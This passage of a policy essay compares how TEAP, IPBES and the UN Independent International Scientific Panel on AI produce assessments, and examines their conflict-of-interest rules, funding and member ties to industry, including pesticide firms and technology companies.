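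By November, TEAP's range was $1,230 million to $1,692 million, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). On 7 November the parties settled on $695 million, little more than half the lowest figure. Only $360 million was new money, and the rest was left over from earlier budgets. The Ozone Secretariat called the support adequate. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates disagreed and said the sum did not reflect countries' real needs.

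The estimate gave every government the same calculation to argue over, but it did not oblige anyone to pay. Because the estimate is public, anyone can see the gap between what the experts thought compliance would cost and what governments provided. If developing countries miss their targets in 2029, they can cite that gap.

### Why TEAP can work this fast

As with CFCs, the treaty had already set how much countries should cut HFCs and by what year. The panel only had to estimate what those cuts would cost, and most of the data came from governments' yearly reports and the fund's own records. A panel asked to assess "the risks of HFCs" would have needed months to agree on what to include.

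Even a narrow question can go unanswered. TEAP's three reports on HFC-23 did not resolve the discrepancy between reported and measured emissions. In November 2026 the parties asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for more analysis and encouraged governments to share their data voluntarily.

TEAP also saves the time that a new body would spend finding members and learning the subject. Within weeks of the request, it had people at the December meeting of the fund's Executive Committee. One task force member already worked as a modeller of emissions of these gases, and another wrote HFC plans for developing countries. The members work only in English, so they don't have to wait for translation.

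The same familiarity brings a possible conflict of interest. Several members disclosed in the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Replenishment Task Force (Decision XXXVII/6) Members* that they consult for the UN agencies that run the fund's projects, and a larger fund could mean more of that work. It's hard to see who else would know what a project costs, but donors have some reason to check the high estimates carefully.

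Finally, TEAP saves time because it does not negotiate its text with governments. They can ask for another scenario, as they did in July, but they cannot rewrite the text or delete a scenario they dislike. Even with these advantages, the parties waited more than six months for the first estimate.

### What the speed costs

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat warns new members that serving on TEAP takes "a significant commitment of time and effort" on top of their other work. Much of the work falls to a few people. Maranion and Marta Pizano both served on the funding task force while helping to prepare TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026), which was also due in May. Pizano also co-chairs both TEAP and its methyl bromide committee, although under the rules TEAP's co-chairs should preferably not run a committee as well.

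The parties asked to have the funding report two months before the July meeting, and it came out about a week late. That is a small delay for a calculation covering 144 countries. The parties also asked for separate scenarios for countries that might volunteer to cut HFCs ahead of schedule. The task force told them this request was "challenging", offered its two payment schedules as a way to address it, and invited other proposals.

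In November 2026 the parties reduced some of the work. The methyl bromide and foams committees will now report every two years unless governments need something sooner, and some technical meetings will be held in person less often. The parties also agreed to restructure the committee on medical and chemical uses. These changes were part of a wider effort to save money, so they may reduce members' workload without giving TEAP any more expertise.

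As on the methyl bromide committee in 2004, most members work unpaid, and the Ozone Secretariat covers travel mainly for those from developing countries. Maranion's agency pays her costs. Two industry associations reimburse Rajan Rajendran, who co-chairs the refrigeration committee, and Adam Chattaway uses his own money when the British government and the Secretariat don't cover everything. This arrangement makes TEAP cheap, but an employer or ministry can weaken the panel by cutting a travel budget.

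The Ozone Secretariat's finances are also uncertain. In July 2026 it warned that its cash would fall below the required reserve by 2031 if only three-quarters of contributions arrived and it kept spending 85 per cent of its budget. It said it would then be unable to support the parties.

Few outsiders can check a report before it is published, because the drafts are confidential. TEAP reviewed the funding report in April, but more than half of its roughly 20 members were reviewing their own work, because 12 of them were also among the task force's 18 members. Jack Schick wrote in his essay for the Belfer Center that the members' wider technical communities review TEAP's reports. The rules do not require this before publication, but they allow anyone to comment afterwards and require the co-chairs of the group that wrote the report to reply.

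Mistakes do get through. For example, TEAP had to issue a correction to its September 2023 supplement on the fund. The July meeting works as a late form of peer review, since governments have two months to find problems and TEAP has time to fix them before anyone decides. But these reviewers are the governments that will pay or receive the money.

TEAP also has little say over what it studies. The parties' decisions determine most of its work, though it can raise other matters in its yearly progress report. If no government asks about a problem, or enough governments want to avoid it, TEAP may never examine it in depth.

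A task force has some room to go beyond its instructions. The funding report included a chapter on recovering and reusing old refrigerants, which the parties had not specifically asked for. The chapter described the work needed but did not add its cost to the total. In July the parties asked for a cost estimate.

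## Biodiversity assessments on pollinators and on business

IPBES, which dates from 2012 and has more than 150 member states, assesses biodiversity. Governments choose the subjects of its assessments, nominate most of the authors and negotiate every sentence of the summaries, whereas they cannot edit the reports that TEAP sends them. Two IPBES assessments dealt closely with companies. IPBES chose two authors who worked for pesticide makers for its assessment on pollinators, which governments approved in 2016. For the assessment on business, which governments approved in 2026, the authors had to assess companies that often do not publish the relevant data or do not have it.

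### From a request to an approved summary

The plenary, where every member government has a seat, makes the main decisions. Between its sessions, a Bureau of regional representatives handles administration, and a Multidisciplinary Expert Panel of 25 elected scientists oversees the science. In January 2015 IPBES adopted the following procedure for a standard assessment:

1. Governments, treaty bodies and others send in requests. The expert panel and the Bureau rank them, and the plenary decides which to pursue.
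2. A group of experts works out the scope in detail, including the policy questions, the chapters, the methods and the cost. The plenary normally approves this before anyone starts writing.
3. Governments nominate authors, and scientific organisations and similar bodies may suggest names too. The expert panel makes the selection and may take no more than 20 per cent of it from the organisations' lists.
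4. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts have six to eight weeks to comment.
5. The authors write a second draft and a first draft of the summary for policymakers. Governments and experts comment on both, usually for at least eight weeks.
6. The authors prepare final drafts, and governments comment once more.
7. The plenary accepts the full report and approves the summary.

The plenary accepts the chapters as a whole but approves the summary line by line and by consensus, so one government can hold up a sentence. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) describes governments proposing changes and the authors checking them against the full report. The authors may also suggest a better place for a point that a government wants to include.

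This check protects the summary against false statements better than against omissions. The authors can refuse if a government wants to add a sentence that the evidence contradicts, but a summary still agrees with the report after a true, embarrassing sentence is deleted. The summary can also affect the chapters, because after acceptance the authors may change them only to fix small errors or to match the summary.

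IPBES also has a fast track for urgent or simpler subjects, which replaces the detailed scoping with a shorter one and drops a round of review. Governments and experts comment together on the first drafts, sometimes for only six weeks, and the authors then write the final versions. The fast track still ends with line-by-line approval.

The standard process takes four years, according to *Summary of the Twelfth Session of the Plenary* (Bansard, Bertram and colleagues, 2026). Tony Oweke's Council on Foreign Relations analysis gives a three-year cycle.

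Under the rules on evidence, authors should rely on public, peer-reviewed literature. They may use unpublished material if they justify its use, identify the source and let any reviewer who asks see it. Newspapers, blogs and privately shared scientific results do not count as evidence. If a journal has not accepted a new paper before the final draft goes to governments, authors must remove the paper and every argument that depends on it.

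IPBES drafts are confidential while the work is under way. After the plenary has accepted a report, IPBES publishes the drafts sent out for review, the comments on them and the authors' reply to each comment. These records let an outsider trace how a disputed passage changed, and TEAP publishes nothing like them.

### What authors declare and who decides

The UN Environment Programme had its *Draft conflict of interest policy and procedures* ready by the end of 2012, but governments did not adopt a policy until the January 2015 plenary. IPBES's *Conflict of interest policy and implementation procedures* covers the Bureau, the expert panel, support staff, the authors responsible for a report's content, and the review editors, who oversee how authors deal with comments. It does not mention contributing authors, whom a chapter's authors can recruit to help with particular passages.

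The policy defines a conflict of interest much as TEAP's rules do. Like those rules, it does not treat a strong opinion as a conflict in itself and relies on a balanced choice of authors instead.

The disclosure form has three questions. The first covers professional and other non-financial interests, such as a seat on the board of an advocacy group. The second covers the financial interests of nominees and their close relatives, including jobs, consultancies, investments, patents and research funding from companies. The third covers anything else that could affect the nominee's objectivity. Nominees need to list only what they judge significant and relevant. They send the form to the secretariat before their appointment and must report later changes.

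A Committee on Conflicts of Interest reviews the forms. It has three members from the Bureau, five from the UN's regions and a legal expert from the organisation that hosts the secretariat. If the committee finds a conflict, it tries to resolve it with the person concerned, who might sell shares or stay out of certain discussions. Someone who cannot resolve a conflict cannot take part, but may appeal to the Bureau, whose decision is binding. The three Bureau members on the committee can apparently also hear the appeal, since the rules require people to withdraw only from cases about themselves.

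TEAP members judge one another's conflicts of interest. IPBES handles this better because a separate committee decides before the work begins. But TEAP's declarations are online, while IPBES keeps its forms confidential and destroys them five years after the person's role ends. The public can see who an IPBES author works for and who nominated them, but not what the author declared or whether the committee set conditions for letting them stay.

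### Two company scientists on the pollination assessment

The *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment on pollinators* reports that nearly 90 per cent of wild flowering plant species and more than three-quarters of the leading types of food crop depend at least partly on animals for pollination. When IPBES chose the subject in December 2013, scientists were arguing over how much neonicotinoids, a widely used group of insecticides, had contributed to the loss of bees. Bayer and Syngenta both made these insecticides, and the European Union had just restricted three of them.

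IPBES's *Experts*, the assessment's author list, includes Christian Maus of Bayer and Helen Thompson of Syngenta among 42 lead authors. CropLife International, the pesticide industry's trade association, had nominated both. The other organisations that nominated chapter authors were universities, research institutes and scientific networks, and the rules seem intended for bodies like these. They describe eligible bodies as scientific organisations, centres of excellence and "institutions known for their work and expertise". CropLife could qualify only under a generous reading of the last category.

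Maus worked on the introductory chapter. Thompson was one of ten authors on the chapter about why pollinators were declining, which covered pesticides. Neither led a chapter. Thompson's chapter had four coordinating lead authors, who worked for public research institutions in Hungary, China, the United States and Germany.

Many scientists considered the two appointments a conflict of interest that could damage trust in IPBES as a whole. Others thought that company scientists had useful knowledge and would help spread the findings within their firms. On 11 December 2014, *Nature* published a letter of objection, Hochkirch, McGowan and Van Der Sluijs's *Publishing* (2014), subtitled "Biodiversity reports need author rules".

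At that point IPBES had only an interim arrangement for conflicts of interest. In a note that IISD summarised, it argued that assessments would be strong and protected against bias and conflicts as long as relevant experts took part in writing and reviewing them. Anne Larigauderie, then the head of IPBES's secretariat, replied to the critics in Nature with *Pollinator assessment* (Larigauderie, 2015), published on 15 January, during the Bonn plenary that adopted the permanent policy. The critics were right that the rules were missing, and IPBES adopted rules within weeks, although a draft had existed for two years. But IPBES had already chosen the pollination authors, and Maus and Thompson remained on the list.

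### What the pollination report concluded about pesticides

The plenary approved the summary in Kuala Lumpur in February 2016. Future Earth's *Bees in decline* reports that the assessment involved 77 experts and about 3,000 scientific papers, and puts the annual economic value of pollinators at $235 billion to $577 billion.

The summary's conclusions on pesticides were cautious. Controlled experiments had shown that insecticides can kill pollinators or harm them in less obvious ways. The few field studies with realistic doses gave conflicting results, and researchers had not established how harm to individual insects affected whole colonies and wild populations. The summary cited a recent field study in which neonicotinoids harmed the survival and reproduction of wild pollinators, but described the evidence on managed honeybee colonies as conflicting. It also listed ways to reduce the danger,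 including using less pesticide, controlling pests by other means and preventing spray from drifting.

There is no direct evidence that either company scientist changed these conclusions. Both companies could accept a finding that the evidence conflicted, but that finding may also have been correct, given how few field studies there were. A summary written to please the companies would be unlikely to highlight the study on wild pollinators or advise farmers to use less pesticide.

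The University of Reading has argued that intensive review kept the report unbiased, transparent and objective. It made this argument in a case study for the REF, Britain's official assessment of university research, in which it claimed credit for the work of Simon Potts, co-chair of the pollinator assessment. Several rounds of review make it hard to misreport a study. They are less good at showing whether the report gives each study the right weight, and a company scientist's influence would be hardest to see in that weighting.

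IDDRI, a French policy institute, made a different criticism, that the assessment neglected the economic and political choices behind the decline of pollinators, although there was plenty of research on them. Most authors came from biology and agricultural science, and governments seldom ask for criticism of their own farm policies. These are simpler explanations for the gap than influence by pesticide makers, who might have welcomed it.

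Comparing the pesticide passages in each published draft with the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies would test for influence more directly. It is probably too late to check what Maus and Thompson declared, because IPBES would have destroyed their forms in about 2021 if it applied its five-year rule.

Even without evidence of harm, having a Syngenta employee co-write the chapter on pesticides was a poor choice. The engineers on the ozone panel advised on how to replace a product after governments had agreed to cut it, whereas Thompson and her co-authors had to judge whether her employer's products were dangerous. No rival company stood to gain by contradicting her, since the other company on the list sold the same kind of insecticide. Pesticide makers test their own products and know those tests better than anyone, so there was good reason to want her knowledge. But IPBES could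 have got much of it by asking her to review drafts or contribute material, and left the conclusions to people without a stake in them.

### The business assessment and its timetable

A 2018 decision by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity led IPBES to study business, and its plenary approved the scope in July 2022. The assessment was "methodological", mainly examining how companies can measure their effects on nature and their dependence on it. Governments finished negotiating the summary at 11:59 p.m. on 7 February 2026, according to The Biodiversity Consultancy's *The IPBES Assessment* (2026), and approved it in Manchester the next morning.

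Bansard and colleagues call it IPBES's first fast-track assessment and say it took a little more than two years. Carbon Brief's *IPBES* gives three years and 79 experts. It was probably not the first, because IUCN's *Biodiversity assessment reports on pollination and on scenarios and modelling launched* had used the same term for the pollination assessment. The different durations presumably depend on when one starts counting. A fairer comparison starts each time with the plenary's go-ahead and ends with the approved summary:

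| Assessment | Procedure | Go-ahead | Approval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollinators | Fast track | December 2013 | February 2016 | 2 years 2 months |
| Links between biodiversity, water, food and health ("nexus") | Standard | June 2021 | December 2024 | 3 years 6 months |
| Transformative change | Standard | June 2021 | December 2024 | 3 years 6 months |
| Business | Fast track | July 2022 | February 2026 | 3 years 7 months |
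| Monitoring of biodiversity | Fast track | September 2023 | Due in second half of 2027 | About 4 years |
| Spatial planning | Fast track | September 2023 | Due in second half of 2027 | About 4 years |

After ordering the fast-track business assessment, governments waited a month longer for it than for two standard assessments, though the experts may well have needed only about two years to write it. The fast track did save some time before the go-ahead, because the standard assessments had a longer scoping stage.

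The plenary's calendar explains part of this. The monitoring assessment is due to be finished in 2026, but the Bureau thought it would be difficult to hold two plenaries in one year, so governments will not consider the summary until the second half of 2027. By then the report will have been finished for many months, whereas the line-by-line negotiation in Manchester took five days.

Some participants in Manchester complained that the short timetable had strained the experts and left governments too little chance to comment. Steve Polasky, one of the three co-chairs, said the authors had responded to more than 6,000 comments. Others valued the fast track as a way to keep up with changing science and policy. The plenary asked for a review of how fast-track assessments had gone. It also decided to let governments do an extra review of the next two fast-track assessments, which restores some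 of the work the fast track was supposed to remove.

### Authors from finance and consulting

The three co-chairs of the business assessment came from a UN conservation centre and two universities, but several other authors had ties to the private sector. Author affiliations in the summary include Robeco Switzerland, part of an asset management group (IPBES, 2026). Those in the chapter on how business depends on biodiversity include EY denkstatt, a sustainability consultancy that belongs to the accounting firm EY (IPBES, 2026). Laura Sonter, a coordinating lead author of the assessment, is science and policy director at The Biodiversity Consultancy, and IPBES lists her under the University of Queensland.

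These firms have a commercial interest too, although they may look like safer choices than Bayer and Syngenta because none of them makes pesticides or clears forests. Consultancies sell advice on measuring and managing effects on nature, and the assessment concluded that businesses should do more of both. It also named the demand for monitoring and reporting as a business opportunity. The conclusion seems sound and most of the authors had nothing to sell, but a reader would learn more from a short published declaration for each author than from a list of affiliations that leaves out one of the employers.

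The assessment also needed these people because they know things that academics often do not. An asset manager, for example, knows which figures an investor would use. According to the summary, much of the relevant scientific literature is not written for a business audience, which has slowed its use.

### What the assessment found, and what companies do not disclose

The central finding of *The methodological assessment report on the impact and dependence of business* (IPBES, 2026) is that every business depends on biodiversity and affects it, directly or through its suppliers and customers. A supermarket, for instance, uses little land of its own, but the food it sells comes from farms and the sea.

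The Business and Biodiversity Assessment estimated that in 2023, $7.3 trillion in public and private finance went to activities that directly harmed nature. Only about 3% as much, $220 billion, went to conserving biodiversity or using it sustainably. Of the $7.3 trillion, about $4.9 trillion was private money and $2.4 trillion was public subsidies. The assessment concluded that activities that are profitable under current conditions often harm biodiversity, and that individual companies cannot change this. Governments would have to reform subsidies, regulations and financial rules. Businesses often lobby to keep harmful subsidies in place.

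Much of the assessment compares methods of measuring a company's effects on biodiversity by their coverage, their accuracy, and whether they can detect a change that the company itself caused. No method did well on all three in every situation. A mining company can count species around its pit, which is accurate but doesn't cover its suppliers. A bank with thousands of borrowers has to estimate from averages for each industry and region. These estimates cover all the borrowers, but they may not change if one borrower stops polluting a river.

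The authors found that companies could already do more with existing methods, but that few of them do. They attributed the shortage of company data to several causes:

- Disclosure is often voluntary and not widespread, so companies are usually not held to account.
- Many companies have never measured their effects and lack the knowledge to do it.
- Supply chains are opaque, and a manufacturer may not know which farm or forest its materials came from.
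- Companies that do report use different measures, so nobody can compare them or add them up.

As a result, investors cannot reliably choose the less harmful company, and the authors could not fully compare how much damage different industries do. They did identify several industries with relatively high direct effects, including agriculture, energy, mining and construction, but rated this finding "established but incomplete". They recommended that companies collect and share comparable information on their activities and locations. They also wrote that governments and financial regulators could "promote or mandate" disclosure, wording that leaves the choice to governments.

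IPBES has no power to demand the missing data, and its rules would make data offered in confidence hard to use. Authors would have to give the secretariat a copy and let reviewers see it on request. No company would send its supplier list on those terms. The CFC producers gave their figures to an accountant who published only totals, but IPBES has no such intermediary. Its rules make its reports easy to check, but they also mean that an assessment of business relies mostly on what businesses have chosen to publish and what outsiders can measure.

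### How governments changed and delayed summaries

Governments meeting in Manchester argued over at least seven subjects in the business summary, according to Bansard and colleagues. One was whether to show how much harmful finance goes to particular industries. Some countries were keen to include the figures, and others strongly opposed including them. The approved summary gives only the global totals and states that there are "considerable differences between business sectors", with a footnote citing the section of the full report that has the numbers.

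The approved text also shows signs of other disputes. The heading of one key message states that all businesses have a responsibility to address their effects on biodiversity, but a few lines later the summary calls the level of that responsibility "a societal decision" and ties it to global goals and national laws. Companies' duty to obtain the consent of Indigenous Peoples applies "in accordance with national legislation", so the summary places little obligation on companies in countries whose laws do not require consent. Bansard and colleagues record disagreement on both points but do not report who proposed the final wording.

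The Oxford Blue, a student newspaper, reported that oil-producing states tried to weaken or remove references to oil and gas. Bansard and colleagues do not list this among the disputes, although the argument over industry figures may have covered oil and gas.

Governments added material too. At their repeated request, the summary mentions alternatives to conventional economic growth, including "degrowth" and the circular economy, in which companies reuse materials instead of discarding them. A panel of company representatives would be unlikely to ask for that. Luthando Dziba, the head of the secretariat, said that governments' contributions had made the summary much better. Governments also find it harder to dismiss text later if they have negotiated its wording.

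The changes in Manchester removed an awkward finding from the summary and left the industry figures in the chapters, where anyone can look them up. But most ministers and journalists read only the summary, so far fewer people will see those figures.

Earlier negotiations had been harder. In 2021, IISD reported that governments' proposals on the scope of the next two assessments were "diametrically opposed" on some issues, so the disputes began before the assessments were written. When the two assessments came up for approval in Namibia in December 2024, participants called the meeting unprecedentedly difficult, mostly because of long negotiations over the nexus assessment. IPBES now plans to consider its next two summaries one after the other instead of at the same time, so that small delegations can follow both.

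Small delegations had trouble in Manchester too. The Democratic Republic of the Congo complained that some drafting sessions had been held only in English. It and Niger also objected that the plenary was about to approve a summary that had not been fully translated into all the UN's official languages. The rules require translation before the plenary, but they cannot guarantee that a text still being revised late the night before will be ready in all six languages.

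### The United States leaves

When the Manchester plenary opened on 3 February 2026, the chair, David Obura, noted that the United States, a founding member of IPBES, had announced that it intended to withdraw. Bansard and colleagues write that the full consequences, including the loss of scientific expertise, are still unclear.

American scientists played a large part in the business assessment. Polasky is American, as are two of the twelve coordinating lead authors, and the chapter on dependence includes the US Environmental Protection Agency among its contributors' affiliations. A government outside IPBES has no vote on its reports, and if the US government also stops nominating experts, Americans would mostly have to be nominated by organisations, whose nominees can fill only a fifth of the places.

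The withdrawal also leaves IPBES with a budget shortfall. Obura said it needed to raise another $2.5 million a year. France pledged an additional €300,000, Japan $200,000 and Britain £500,000 for 2026, together about half of that amount. Not all of this is extra money, because Britain had given £1.3 million in 2025. The plenary noted with concern that few members pay into the trust fund.

Governments did not order a new assessment in Manchester, partly because of money. They postponed the choice between four subjects until the next plenary, in the second half of 2027. Pollution was the clear favourite, and IPBES might have produced a report on it sooner than the UN's separate new panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, which still lacked basic institutional arrangements.

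## The UN's scientific panel on AI and the dispute over its independence

Governments have less control over the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI than over IPBES. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, but governments do not edit its reports, and no plenary of governments adopts its rules. The members therefore had to agree on how to work while writing their first report, which came out less than five months after their appointment. They have described some of their rules in public but have not published a full set. Even people who want the panel to succeed have asked how outsiders could tell whether it is independent.

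### How governments set up the panel

A temporary group of advisers to the UN Secretary-General recommended a scientific panel on AI and a global forum on AI policy in a 2024 report. Governments agreed to both in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future, and spent much of 2025 negotiating the details. Under a June draft (UN, 2025), the panel would issue "scientific assessments". The next draft (UN, 2025) described these as "evidence-based" and added independence as a guiding principle. By July, another draft (UN, 2025) had limited the panel to non-military uses of AI.

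The UN General Assembly adopted the final text, resolution 79/325 (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. It requires the panel to produce one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The panel may also issue thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed, as it did in September 2026. It presents the annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the forum the same resolution created for governments, companies and others to discuss policy.

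According to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for members that autumn. Two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, reviewed the candidates together with the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then proposed 40 people. The 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries, with no more than two from any one country, and serve for three years.

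The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. The American delegate said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The Inquirer reported that she also objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel. The second complaint has some merit, since the FAQ lists the selection criteria but does not explain how the reviewers got from 2,600 names to 40. Ukraine supported the panel but raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

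At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. Bengio is one of the most cited computer scientists in the world and helps run LawZero, a research organisation. Ressa is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Members are unpaid, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a UN press briefing.

### What the resolution left open

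The resolution contains few details about procedure. In his Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Tony Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text because it was politically expedient. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member governments decides how to handle conflicts of interest, how to prepare and approve reports, and what roles the experts have. On the AI panel, the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs decide these matters.

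Developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel that governments might use to influence the panel. This is Oweke's account, and he negotiated for the developing countries, but Ressa's is similar. She told the General Assembly in June that developing countries understand best what it means to depend on systems they did not build and cannot inspect. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an Oxford proposal, would have gone further and put a council of 40 governments beside the experts.

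Both sides had a reasonable case. In Manchester, IPBES governments kept figures on harmful finance in particular industries out of a summary, and AI is at least as sensitive a subject for the countries that lead in it. But the IPBES plenary also adopted a public conflict-of-interest policy, as did the parties to the Montreal Protocol, who have never had the right to edit TEAP's reports. Governments could have adopted rules for the AI panel without gaining any control over its findings.

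Governments agreed much more on keeping technology companies from influencing the panel. They also wanted to protect it from the UN itself, whose agencies compete for money and for authority over AI. Oweke writes that governments did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on a group of UN agencies. The resulting compromise leans towards the office, whose head, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates a secretariat that includes people from ITU and UNESCO. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

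### The rules the panel has described

Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Ressa told governments in June that this duty is continuing, and that the panel also has confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can attend its meetings or see its documents (UN transcript, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Each member is a UN "expert on mission", a status for people who carry out a task for the UN without joining its staff. In that role, they have promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source (preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

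Unlike TEAP's rules, neither the FAQ nor the AI panel's report sets out when or how to recuse a member. Ressa said that when anyone is concerned about undue influence, members discuss it openly among themselves. That may work well among members who trust one another, but outsiders can't tell whether a Google employee stayed in the room while the panel discussed Google's models.

The panel's members formed seven working groups, on topics ranging from the science of AI to child safety, and anyone could attend another group's meetings and read its drafts. An editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group dealt with urgent decisions. At a meeting in Madrid in April, the members discussed what would happen if one of them objected to a conclusion strongly enough to hold up the whole report. They decided that each member would read the final text and either sign off or refuse,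 and that the report would record any refusal at the end. This meant that no member could veto the majority's view, and none refused to sign off.

This is a sensible procedure for a report with a fixed deadline, but it records only disagreements serious enough for a member to reject the text. Smaller ones disappear during drafting. Bengio said that seeking consensus sometimes meant keeping to points on which a "sufficient majority" agreed, but he did not say how large that was. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She may be right, but only if the claims the panel left out were mostly more alarming than those it kept. Some may have been more reassuring, and readers cannot check.

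The rules on contact with companies are the least clear. The panel may consult outside experts informally. Citizen Portal's summary quotes a UN official as expecting "bidirectional engagement" with private laboratories, with safeguards against conflicts of interest. At the June meeting the European Union asked how the panel would keep informal consultations transparent and free of bias. Ressa's answer covered disclosure and access to meetings, but not whom members talk to outside them. Bengio said the panel might set up a mechanism for consulting outsiders. Britain asked whether the panel would publish its methodology and how members and non-members had divided the drafting. The co-chairs described the drafting in general terms but did not say whether they would publish the methodology.

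Several things that a reader would need in order to judge the panel's independence are therefore unpublished:

- the members' declarations of interest, and who reviews them
- any decision to keep a member out of a discussion
- the majority that a disputed finding needs
- records of meetings and of consultations with companies or other outsiders
- the amount each donor gave, and on what conditions

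IPBES also keeps its declarations of interest secret, but a separate committee reviews them under published rules. TEAP publishes its declarations online. The AI panel has so far offered the public neither of these safeguards.

### Members who work for technology companies

Oweke points out that four of the 40 experts have their main jobs at large American technology companies, and doubts whether governments can protect the panel from the industry's influence. The biographies in the UN's *Panel Members* show who they are, along with two others who hold senior posts at companies elsewhere:

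| Member | Company | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft | Leads its AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation |
| Maximilian Nickel | Meta | Research director |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce | Chief scientist, also a professor at Stanford |
| Andrei Neznamov | Sberbank, Russia | Managing director of human-centric AI |
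| Román Orús | Multiverse Computing, Spain | Co-founder and chief scientific officer |

Two more members have posts at smaller firms. Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of an AI services company, and Awa Bousso Dramé is chief executive of CoastGIS. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud but now directs a research laboratory in China. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Company employees are a small minority of the panel and cannot block a finding. They also know things about training and running large models that few academics have had the chance to learn. But they have to help judge how dangerous their employers' products are, so their position is more like that of the Syngenta scientist on the pollinator assessment than that of TEAP's CFC engineers.

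A full-page box in the panel's report calls open-source AI "a critical pillar of the modern technological landscape" and names Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Sberbank's GigaChat among the models that made it so. Three of those four companies employ a member of the panel, and another member founded the fourth company's cloud business. The box may be fair, since any history of open models would have to mention most of these, and it also warns that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its developer has released it. But a short list of recusals would have shown whether Nickel or Neznamov wrote the passage, commented on it or took no part in it.

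Members' ties to governments can be just as strong. Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics, and Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. TEAP bars anyone who currently represents a government under its treaty, but the AI panel relies on members' promise to act in a personal capacity. That promise matters because the panel describes which countries are ahead, which depend on others and which policies have worked.

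### Grants, donors and donors' investments

The report credits four donors with making the panel's work possible: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. It does not state how much each gave or how much of the help was in kind. At the June briefing Bengio asked governments to pay for more in-person meetings, because the one in Madrid had been so productive. A panel that has to ask for money like this depends on its donors' goodwill, even if none of them ever mentions the contents of a report.

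A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism so far, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argued that the panel asks the public to trust its members as scientists without publishing what would justify that trust, though they stressed that they had no evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They also found it awkward that a report warning about the concentration of power in rich countries and firms depended on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. They proposed a standing conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules, itemised declarations for each member, pooled funding and a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat.

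Their article discloses at the end that Virginia Dignum sat on the advisory group that recommended creating the panel, that the authors' laboratory has grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation, and that the website that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. These disclosures give more information about possible conflicts of interest than the UN's biographies of the panel's members do.

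In September 2026 the British news outlet Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), which reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts". This may be less bad than it sounds, because it would be hard to find 40 leading AI experts with no conflicts at all, and disclosure rules are meant to reveal them. How serious each conflict was and what the panel did about it matter more than whether any existed.

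The accusations against the panel concern several kinds of tie, which differ in how directly they could affect a member's judgement. Employment is the most direct. Nickel is paid by Meta, whose models the panel assesses, so a finding that hurt the company could in principle hurt him. A research grant is usually less direct, because a foundation that pays for a laboratory may sell nothing, though the researcher will probably want the grant renewed. A donor's other investments are the least direct. If a donor supports a member's institute and also owns part of an AI company, the member gains nothing when the company prospers. The donor might gain, but would have to influence the member through the grant, and it is hard to guess in which direction, since people who invest in AI companies also fund research on the dangers of AI.

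A disclosure form like TEAP's would show jobs and grants, but not normally what else a donor owns. A question about any large donor's known stakes in AI developers would be worth adding, because a few wealthy people finance both the companies and their critics. But treating a donor's stake as equal to a job at Meta would disqualify many academics for interests they do not have.

Some critics see the industry's influence in the panel's warnings. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that talk of existential risk works as free advertising for AI companies because it makes their products sound immensely powerful. This claim is difficult to test, because if both reassurance and alarm serve the industry, no finding could count as evidence of independence. Tucker and colleagues make a more useful version of the point. They think the report's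 emphasis on the most advanced models and on catastrophic risk resembles the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, and they ask the panel to explain how it chose and ranked its topics.

Both co-chairs have strong public views, and Bengio told reporters in July that they take part in policy debates outside the panel. This makes the balance of the membership more important, though it is not in itself a conflict of interest. The report is more varied than the criticism suggests. Most of the eight findings it puts first are about languages, human rights, misinformation, inequality between countries and what it takes to make AI useful. The catastrophic risks are more prominent in the executive summary, which is all that many officials will read.

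### The preliminary report

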